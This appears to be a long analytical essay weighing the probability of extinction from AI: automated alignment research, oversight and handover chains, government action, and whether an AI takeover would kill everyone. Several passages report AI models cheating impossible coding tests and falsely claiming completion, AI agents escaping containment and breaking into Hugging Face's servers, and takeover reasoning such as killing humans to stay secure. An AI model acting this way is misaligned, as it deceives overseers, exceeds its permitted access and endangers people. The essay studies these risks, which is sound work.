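Critics object that the plan assumes what it sets out to achieve. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a 2023 essay that puts the probability of doom at about 90 percent if AGI arrives, asks how using AI to align AI avoids an "infinite, error-prone, regress". If nobody knows how to align Agent 1, developers have no clear reason to trust Agent 0, the helper they trained with the same methods. A scheming helper would be worse than none, since it could sabotage the research and pass its own aims on to its successors.

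Defenders answer that the first helper doesn't need to be perfect, since companies already trust imperfect human researchers with this work. It has to be honest about its research, but it doesn't have to be fit to govern the world. They add that a helper of roughly human ability is much easier to manage than a superintelligence. People can run it thousands of times on problems whose answers they know, compare its work with that of other models and deny it access to anything dangerous.

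Some current models may be good enough in this respect. Hubinger, posting as evhub, compared what Claude 3 Opus and an average human would each want after ideal reflection. He thought the choice between them would be close, but that he would probably pick Claude. He worries more about later models, which is consistent with the first model in a chain of successors being the best aligned.

Honesty about research is a harder test for an AI than good values in general. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from two models released earlier in 2026. When Claude Opus 4.7 faced impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished such a task in 29 percent of samples. Neither result shows scheming, and some newer models cheat much less on ordinary work. But the fault matters a great deal in an AI that does alignment research, because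 aligning the next system may be impossible with the available methods, and people would then need the AI to tell them so.

### Work that is hard to grade

The plan's defenders also point out that checking work is often easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number can take months, while multiplying them to confirm the answer takes a fraction of a second. Mathematicians can use a computer to check every line of a proof they could never have found themselves. If alignment research were also easier to check than to produce, people could safely use work from a system they didn't fully trust.

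Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important parts are not like this. They distinguish crisp tasks, on which experts agree what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, on which they don't. Human judgement is reliable on some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but systematically wrong on others. Deciding what an honesty test implies about a future superintelligence may be one of the latter, because nobody can safely check the answer by giving the system real power.

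This can lead to failure even without sabotage. If everyone knows that the helpers have found no way to align the next system, the developers can at least stop. But if the research looks convincing and contains an error that nobody notices, they will release a misaligned system believing it is safe. Most nineteenth-century physicists made a comparable mistake in believing that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. Experiments and better theories eventually corrected them, and the decades of error did little harm, but a similar error about a superintelligence might kill everyone before anyone could correct it.

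Human researchers make such errors too, but AI's may be harder to catch. Developers train AI partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice. AI also makes mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent puts a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

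A large amount of research may also create false confidence. If five studies each have a 20 percent chance of being wrong and are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is about one in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If copies of one model did all five and shared a blind spot, that chance could be as high as one in five. People can get the overall risk badly wrong by treating the studies as independent, even if each study reports its own uncertainty correctly.

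Oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, compares the problem to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can express a view about dinner, but it has no idea what the question about moving means. People have not fallen that far behind, but *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, a report on a July meeting of researchers and officials, mentions benchmarks on which models have already surpassed the expert graders.

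*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* also describes safety tests that gave models only a fraction of the computing power they have in real use.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, accepts that evaluating the research is a serious obstacle but thinks humanity has "a real shot" at automating it safely. He is most optimistic about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He thinks much of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research, such as working out what alignment should mean, is harder to judge because people can do little more than think about it. Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first and using an enormous amount of it to make the conceptual work safer to automate.

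The success of Chen and colleagues supports the first half of this proposal, but the second half is more doubtful. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts benchmark design as conceptual work and warns that optimizing hard for an imperfect measure could make a system less aligned than following the developers' best guess. He also thinks that anyone who automated conceptual research well would have nearly solved alignment. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued in March that AI could suggest ways to turn a vague worry into a precise question but could not judge whether the question captured the worry. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

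Doubts about grading don't by themselves imply near-certain disaster. Irving wrote the paper on undetected errors with three others, and his conditional estimate is 50 percent. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a debate in August, much of it about whether oversight of this kind could work. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond present human institutions or anything close to them. Irving, now chief scientist at a new organisation called Resolution, signalled strong disagreement.

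### Errors along the chain

Even a reliable method can fail if people have to use it many times. If each handover from one AI system to the next independently has a 95 percent chance of going well, the chance that ten all go well is about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). At 99 percent each, it is about 90 percent. For the chance of at least one failure in ten to exceed 75 percent, each handover would need a chance of failure above about 13 percent.

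Developers could make each handover safer by keeping the difference in ability small, but they would then need more handovers. *AI Alignment Approaches*, a wiki page, summarises a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues of how well weaker systems oversee stronger ones. The weaker systems were 400 Elo points behind, a gap at which a chess player would be expected to score about 9 percent of the points. Oversight succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debates, 13.5 percent in a game about detecting liars, 10 percent in finding backdoors hidden in code and 9.4 percent in a strategy game. Even in debates, oversight failed almost half the time, which is not good enough for a long series of handovers.

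These calculations treat every failure as final, but the chain might correct itself. Cotton-Barratt describes a system that is not fully aligned but is honest with itself and wants to become more aligned, so the changes it makes to itself tend to be improvements. If each generation removed half of the flaws it inherited and added one new flaw, the number of flaws would settle at about two, however long the chain. But if each generation made the inherited flaws 20 percent worse, they would be about six times as bad after ten steps, even with no new ones.

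The regress objection is therefore strongest against a first helper that doesn't care about being corrected. Cotton-Barratt concedes that it would be hard to know whether a system had cared about this from the start. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early successes may leave little margin for error if the method then suddenly fails. By then people would have handed over much of the research and might no longer be able to take it back.

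### How fast AI is speeding up research

A chain of careful handovers takes time, and an intelligence explosion could leave very little. Whether one happens depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI did all AI research and each improvement doubled the amount of research it could do, an improvement that needed 1.5 times as much work as the last would arrive in three-quarters of the time. If the first took six months and this pattern continued, the tenth would take about two weeks, and all ten would take less than two years. If each improvement instead needed three times as much work as the last, each would take 1.5 times as long and progress would slow down. A shortage of chips would also slow it, because extra researchers are of limited use without computers to run their experiments.

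Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, many because it would speed up all the other risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path to automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, and data in five.

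The sample was small and far from random, so the interviews are more useful as a record of the arguments than as a measure of opinion. The team invited 182 people, finding some through their papers on self-improvement and others through personal contacts, including some from an AI safety training programme. Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched earlier sceptical predictions fail, and sceptics said that companies exaggerate to please investors.

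Measurements from 2026 support the company researchers' view, at least on the direction of change. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster.

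The same month, OpenAI gave figures for its own research in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

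The 46 percent figure covers only tasks that people chose to hand over, and two to four hours is short compared with a research project, so the figure does not show that AI does 46 percent of OpenAI's research. Even if AI did 46 percent of all the work instantly, research would go only 1.85 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54), because people would still do the rest at their usual speed. The larger gains come when AI can do nearly everything. The same calculation gives ten times the speed at 90 percent and a hundred times the speed at 99 percent.

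Forecasters therefore disagree mainly about the last part of the work. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports two estimates of the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil of Mechanize put it at about 20 percent, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent. They agreed that the gap was not huge and that a plan was needed even at the lower estimate. Senior figures from several leading companies also accepted, in a statement reproduced by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, that it is hard to predict how automation will affect AI progress.

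### Which research gains more

An AI agent that can design experiments, write code and interpret results can use those skills to make a model more capable or safer. Cotton-Barratt thinks the skills needed for the two overlap so much that automated experimental alignment research will arrive at about the same time as automated capabilities research, so nobody needs to make a special effort to automate it. The two fields may still benefit unequally, because AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others.

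Capabilities researchers usually know when they have succeeded. They train a model, see whether its score rises and try again. Alignment researchers can work the same way on known faults, but they also have to decide whether their tests measure the right thing. The table uses invented shares to show how much this could matter if AI made experimental work ten times faster but judgement no faster.

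| Field | Experimental work | Judgement | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 90% | 10% | 5.3 times |
| Alignment research | 50% | 50% | 1.8 times |

Alignment and capabilities research would both move faster, but alignment would fall behind. METR's finding also suggests this, since it concerns well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. Interviews by Field and colleagues suggest one reason the gap might be smaller. Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad. If so, AI's lack of judgement would slow capabilities research too, though capabilities researchers could still test a doubtful idea by trying it.

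Companies can partly make up for this by choosing what their AI works on. A developer that assigned most of its agents and chips to safety could let alignment catch up, but would risk losing its lead. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a plan in which a leading company stops just short of superintelligence and "burns the lead", using its few months' advantage to do alignment research with its most advanced models. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if governments can't agree on a global pause. At the speed-up in the table, a six-month lead would allow as much alignment research as about 11 months at the old pace. If AI could also do the judgement ten times faster, the same lead would allow five years' worth.

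Alignment research would no longer have to keep up with capabilities research if researchers found an alignment method that worked on every later system. But a faster intelligence explosion makes such a method harder to find, because the final system is less like the ones they have studied.

### A plan or a prediction

In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that if developers did not slow down, there was roughly a one in three chance within a year of superintelligence, by which he meant AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. His estimate of the chance that AI would actually take over in that time is lower. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the top priority is to find out whether such systems are three, six or twelve months away.

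His reasons concern the speed of automated research. In September, Christiano wrote that OpenAI expected to be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, while his own forecast ranged from several months to several years. He thought, on uncertain evidence, that the feedback from AI improving AI might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. If it was, the first six months of full automation could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

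Christiano expects that fixing the flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating, and building better graders, will keep helping for a few more generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of working, so the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

This assessment is consistent with a wide range of estimates. If two independent approaches each had a 50 percent chance of working, there would be a 75 percent chance that at least one worked. That chance would be lower if both depended on the same mistaken assumption. People would also have to know which approach had worked, or be able to use both at once. New methods found by AI would improve the odds only if people or trustworthy helpers could distinguish methods that work from those that are merely convincing.

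Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, describes the hope that AI could help align and oversee its successors as the closest thing to a plan that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have. Attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security disagreed about whether it counts as a plan. In their memos, some treated automated alignment research as a workable strategy, while others asked whether it differed at all from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

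The sceptics have a point, because AI agents will soon do much of the research at these companies whether or not anyone adopts this as a strategy. The claim that these agents will also do alignment research is only a prediction. To make it a plan, a company would have to decide which work to hand over first, how to check it, how much computing power to reserve for it and what result would make the company stop. The experiments on measurable faults answer the first two questions for the easiest part of the work. The answers to the last two depend on what a company is prepared to give up while its competitors keep going.

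## Whether governments would stop or slow development

An estimate of the overall probability of extinction from AI has to account for the chance that governments stop anyone from building superintelligence. Suppose extinction is 95 percent likely if someone builds it, and someone will build it unless governments impose a lasting halt. A 30 percent chance of a halt lowers the overall probability to 66.5 percent (0.95 × 0.7). For the overall probability to stay above 75 percent, the chance of a halt has to be below about 21 percent. That limit is about 6 percent if extinction is only 80 percent likely once someone builds superintelligence, and 25 percent if extinction is certain.

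This calculation assumes that a halt would prevent disaster. To do so, it would have to cover every country able to build superintelligence and last for the whole forecast period. There would also have to be no other cause of disaster, but existing AI could still help people fight a war or gradually take over the work that gives them bargaining power. If a halt still left a 30 percent chance of disaster, perhaps because some governments later abandoned it, the total in the first example would be 75.5 percent instead of 66.5. A pessimist can therefore think governments have a fair chance of halting development and still estimate a probability above 75 percent, if they think the halt is likely enough to fail.

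### Reasons to expect action

Many safety laws followed a disaster. In 1962 Congress began to require proof that new drugs work, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them outside the United States. People who expect governments to act on AI hope for a warning shot, a visible and survivable incident that frightens people into acting. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog relied on this idea when he estimated a 60 percent chance that near misses would lead people to shut down dangerous AI.

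The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is an encouraging example, because it led governments to act after a near miss rather than a disaster. American, British and Soviet officials had argued about nuclear tests for years. Nine months after the crisis, they took less than two weeks to agree on a treaty banning all tests except those underground. But the treaty was a limited measure, and the superpowers went on testing underground and building more weapons.

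Rival states also share an interest in surviving. Suppose a government assigns 100 points to building superintelligence first and safely, 60 to a halt on both sides, 20 to a rival doing so, and zero to extinction. If superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it, winning the race is worth 90 points, and the government will be tempted to break any agreement to halt. If the chance is 50 percent, winning is worth 50 points, and both sides are better off stopping. With these values, the government prefers a halt to winning the race once the chance of extinction exceeds 40 percent.

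Even if both governments prefer to stop, each will race unless it can check that the other has stopped. If its rival races, at the same 50 percent risk, a government with an even chance of winning gets 30 points by racing and 10 by staying out.

The supply of chips may make it possible to check whether developers are complying with limits on AI. The Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. Large data centres use as much electricity as cities and are visible from space. Governments that controlled the chips could count them, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

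Arms control has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Most countries agreed not to acquire them in a 1968 treaty, and nine countries have them today. But that treaty let five countries keep their weapons, while a halt to superintelligence development would bind the countries closest to building it.

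### What voters want

American pollsters found widespread unease about AI in September 2026. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was too fast. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another study in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

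Support for stopping depends heavily on the alternatives a poll offers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll in which 48 percent said AI was already "good enough" and development should pause, while 31 percent said it should continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also mainly found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, reported that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe.

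The public is less supportive of the international cooperation that a halt would need. In May, Fox News found registered voters split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI rules with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Republicans preferred to act independently.

Politicians could nevertheless restrict AI without offending most voters in either party. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans want strict regulation. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. But 39 percent of adults trusted neither party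 to handle AI well, so voters who care about the issue may not know which party to vote for.

### Reasons to doubt it

The Trump administration puts competition with China first. On September 8 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". This treats a rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction, which makes racing attractive even at a high risk.

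Two weeks later Trump dismissed the fear that AI will kill people and compared it to warnings about climate change, which he also considers false. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, adds that experts believe China's best models are behind America's. A country with a lead can slow down without falling behind for as long as the lead lasts. Grace's objection that pessimists treat every pressure as unlimited therefore applies to Bessent too, since competition is a reason to hurry but doesn't rule out every delay.

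Even a government that wanted to act might be too slow. New York's legislature passed an AI safety law in June 2025 that takes effect in January 2027, about 18 months later. Christiano sees roughly a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, which would be before a law on that schedule took effect.

Industry has also weakened proposals before they took effect. NOTUS reports that in May 2026 the White House withdrew an order on testing advanced models after David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. The version Trump signed on June 2 cut the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). It doesn't compel companies to share information about their models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest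 executive order* (2026). JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* quotes Representative Don Beyer, who complained that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful evaluation.

The government buys AI as well as regulating it. Three days after the order, Trump told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

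Even governments that wanted to stop would find it difficult to verify that others had stopped. Inspectors can count chips, but a chip training a more capable model looks much like one answering customers' questions. People can develop better training methods in an ordinary office, and thieves can copy them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

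### The federal response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers. The attack was close to the kind of warning shot that optimists had hoped for, because it was public and alarming but killed nobody. On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible, the White House was monitoring the incident (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Officials finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but still hadn't published it a month later (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

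The most visible federal response came on September 29, when Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

- They monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep the models from hacking other systems.
- An internal team confirms that these controls work.
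- An independent outsider assesses them as well.
- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding". The accord says that governments might eventually turn its measures into law, and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's checks might catch problems earlier, but they don't limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may improve it. An audit would slow development only if a board delayed a model because of it.

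Bessent would rather use lawsuits to hold companies liable for what they build than write new rules. Barack Obama objected that the country does not treat airlines, drug companies or food companies this way. The objection is stronger for extinction, because a company that caused it would never pay damages. Liability could still make companies more careful about smaller accidents, and the courts may soon test this. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

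The lack of binding limits five months after the break-in should lower someone's hopes more if they expected responsive governments to act quickly. Suppose a person initially saw a 60 percent chance that governments would respond strongly to AI accidents, and thought that other governments would impose binding limits within five months of such a break-in only 2 percent of the time. If they thought responsive governments would do so 20 percent of the time, the lack of limits lowers the 60 percent to 55 percent. If they thought responsive governments would do so 70 percent of the time, it falls to 31 percent. An accident that killed thousands of people might produce a much stronger response, but a series of small accidents could get people used to them.

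### State laws and a proposed ban

States have gone further than the federal government. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe three laws that cover the largest developers.

| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days |
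| New York | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Similar rules, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before training a more capable model, prove that the model is safe, or stop if nobody knows how to control it. The penalties are also small. New York's law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation costs at most $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

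The laws show that lobbying has limits. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, but Illinois passed a law requiring them anyway. Incident reports and audits could also give legislators the evidence they need for stricter rules.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter federal law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee it. Critics object to the list of traits, as the title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) suggests. Any such law is hard to draft, because a broad definition prohibits products that people already use,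 while a narrow one may apply only when a system is already too dangerous to stop.

Congress has not passed the bill. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, aimed directly at preventing an intelligence explosion. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so until then either ban would need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

### Companies that ask for a slower race

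In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" by slowing the development of the most capable models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly agreed. OpenAI had already paused parts of its most advanced work after the break-in. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed for much longer. Legislators who want to slow AI can quote these statements from the people building it, which makes regulation easier.

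Competition makes it hard for one company to slow down alone, and an agreement between companies may be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law ordering every company to slow down would avoid most of the problem,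 because the companies would not have to make an agreement with each other.

Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's cooperation. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by The Jerusalem Post, that their version of pacing the frontier is "don't speed up a lot", and added, "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down." The companies' conduct in September partly supports him. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

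### The treaty that MIRI proposes

MIRI believes that governments can still avert catastrophe through a "sufficiently aggressive policy response". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by MIRI researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop progress towards superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, while everyone continued to use existing AI.

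The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of training runs that use more than 10²². Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times the upper limit to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Owners of more than about 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in registered facilities, where inspectors could check their use. The treaty would also prohibit research into more efficient training methods, because such methods could make the limits useless.

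That research ban addresses one of the main objections, that better methods would let developers build dangerous systems without exceeding the computing limit. If such methods halved the computing power needed every year, a system that needs a thousand times the limit today would fit under it in about ten years. But a ban on research is much harder to enforce than a ban on large data centres, and it would restrict scientists' freedom. AI agents that already do research could make secret work even easier. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be enough if governments adopted it now, but they accept that further advances could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

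Enforcement might itself cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries should be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre by force if diplomacy fails. They consider a strike less dangerous than letting the data centre keep running, which follows if superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at 5 percent would be much less willing to threaten a nuclear power.

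Other critics worry about the harm the treaty would do if it worked. People would wait longer for medicines that more capable AI might discover, and the authority that controlled the world's chips would have enormous power. Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, doubt that governments can keep AI in a few hands and think trying to do so leaves society less resilient when control fails. MIRI can answer that resilience is of little use against a superintelligence, but that answer again depends on its view of the danger.

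### Slowing, pausing and halting

The proposed treaty would halt development, but most of the voters polled wanted something weaker. Slowing means development continues but takes longer. A pause stops it for a fixed time, and a halt stops it until people have good reason to think they can continue safely. The table gives invented but plausible estimates of the risk that would remain after each.

| Measure | Risk for a pessimist | Risk for a moderate |
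|---|---|---|
| No action | 95% | 50% |
| Slowing, so that development takes two years longer | 93% | 35% |
| Pausing for ten years | 80% | 20% |
| Halting for as long as the forecast runs | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The pessimist's figures fall slowly because MIRI thinks safe superintelligence might take several generations of research, and two more years would leave most of that work undone. The moderate expects researchers to learn a great deal from systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones, so even a short delay is valuable if it comes once those systems exist. An earlier delay would help less.

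Suppose a pessimist and a moderate both see a 40 percent chance that governments slow development, a 15 percent chance that they pause it and a 10 percent chance that they halt it. The pessimist's estimate of the probability of extinction then falls from 95 percent to about 82 percent, and the possibility of a halt accounts for more than three-quarters of that drop. The moderate's estimate falls from 50 percent to about 35 percent, and the possibility of slowing contributes the most. News of audits or a longer review period can therefore reassure a moderate but barely affect a pessimist.

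If the other chances in this example stay the same, the pessimist's total would fall below 75 percent if the chance of a halt reached about 18 percent. A chance below 18 percent is easy to defend for the next few years, because no American government has yet imposed even a pause, the administration openly opposes one, and a halt would also need China's agreement. It is harder to defend for a forecast that runs to 2100, which includes many more elections and probably more accidents, unless superintelligence arrives before governments have had time to respond to them.

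## Whether an AI takeover would kill everyone

On the strict reading, an AI takeover counts as doom only if everyone dies. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI took over, there would be about a 25 percent chance of literal extinction, and about half of the people now living would die in expectation. The second figure is an average over possible outcomes, from hardly any deaths to the death of everyone.

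Greenblatt's colleague Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent and mostly agrees with him about what would follow. Multiplying that by Greenblatt's 25 percent chance that a takeover would cause extinction gives roughly a 9 percent chance of extinction from a takeover in that period. Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within the next 300 years. He expects most of the deaths to come within a few years but thinks full extinction could take much longer, so the chance that everyone is dead ten years from now would be lower than 9 percent.

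If Greenblatt's figure is right, the chance of extinction from an AI takeover would be only 25 percent even if a takeover were certain. For that chance to exceed 75 percent when a takeover is 90 percent likely, a takeover would need to have a more than 83 percent chance of killing everyone. If a takeover is at most 75 percent likely, the chance of extinction from it can't exceed 75 percent.

### Why people might die

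Greenblatt considers three causes of death and estimates how likely each is to finish off humanity after a takeover.

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given takeover |
|---|---|
| Side effects of the AI's industry | 15% |
| The takeover itself, or killing people to stay in power | 5%, if industry does not cause extinction |
| An AI that actively wants people dead, or changed beyond recognition | 4% |

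The largest figure doesn't depend on the AI being hostile. An AI with nearly all the power on Earth and no concern for people would probably build power plants, factories and computers as fast as it could. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on their book's website, suggest that it might boil the oceans to cool its computers. It might also surround the Sun with solar panels, leaving too little light on Earth for plants to grow. Christiano finds the first kind of danger much more plausible than the second. He expects rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate long before the loss of sunlight became a danger.

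People could also be a threat to an AI. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them looks easier than watching them all forever. One reader answered that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person without using many more resources than it takes to keep that person alive. This is a good answer if the AI's position is secure, but an AI only slightly more capable than its opponents might find mass killing the safest way to win.

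Human coups usually kill a small share of the population, which Greenblatt finds somewhat reassuring. But coup leaders generally want a country to rule, and other governments may punish them for a massacre. An AI that could run its own economy would have neither reason for restraint.

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely reason is a conflict between several AI systems. An AI that has already won would lose almost nothing by waiting a few days, but one that still has rivals could lose a large share of everything they are fighting over. Soares doesn't expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. So although a very fast intelligence explosion makes takeover more likely, it would also remove one of the main reasons to expect takeover to kill everyone.

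### Why an AI might leave survivors

A superintelligence would have to give up very little to keep people alive. It could build up industry until it was able to make shelters, move people into them, and then continue expanding. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The delay would lose it less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. Christiano puts the share at between a trillionth and a billionth. For comparison, he puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife or honouring gods that most people don't believe in.

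Sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that a very weak motive might be enough. An AI trained on human writing might acquire a slight concern for people or a habit of leaving other creatures alone. It might also spare people because it expects something in return.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* describes a bargain that could lead an AI to spare people after a takeover. A civilisation that had kept control of its AI could run simulations in which an AI believes it has taken over, and reward the AI if it spares the simulated humans. An AI that had really taken over couldn't be sure it wasn't in one of these simulations. Suppose it thought there was a one in a thousand chance that it was, and that sparing people would use a billionth of its resources. It would gain on average by sparing them if the reward were worth more than about a millionth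 of those resources. The bargain would appeal even more to an AI that mainly wanted to survive, because one extra planet would be of little use to it and failing the test might get it switched off.

Greenblatt estimates a roughly 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, be racing other AI systems, or never act on the motive, as people and companies rarely act on their least important aims. This leaves a 68 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a slight motive exists and is enough. He raises this to about 75 percent because some AI systems might care about people much more, and others might not want rapid industrial growth. In the remaining 25 percent, the side effects of industry kill a large share of humanity, which includes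 a 15 percent chance that they kill everyone.

### Cheap things that nobody does

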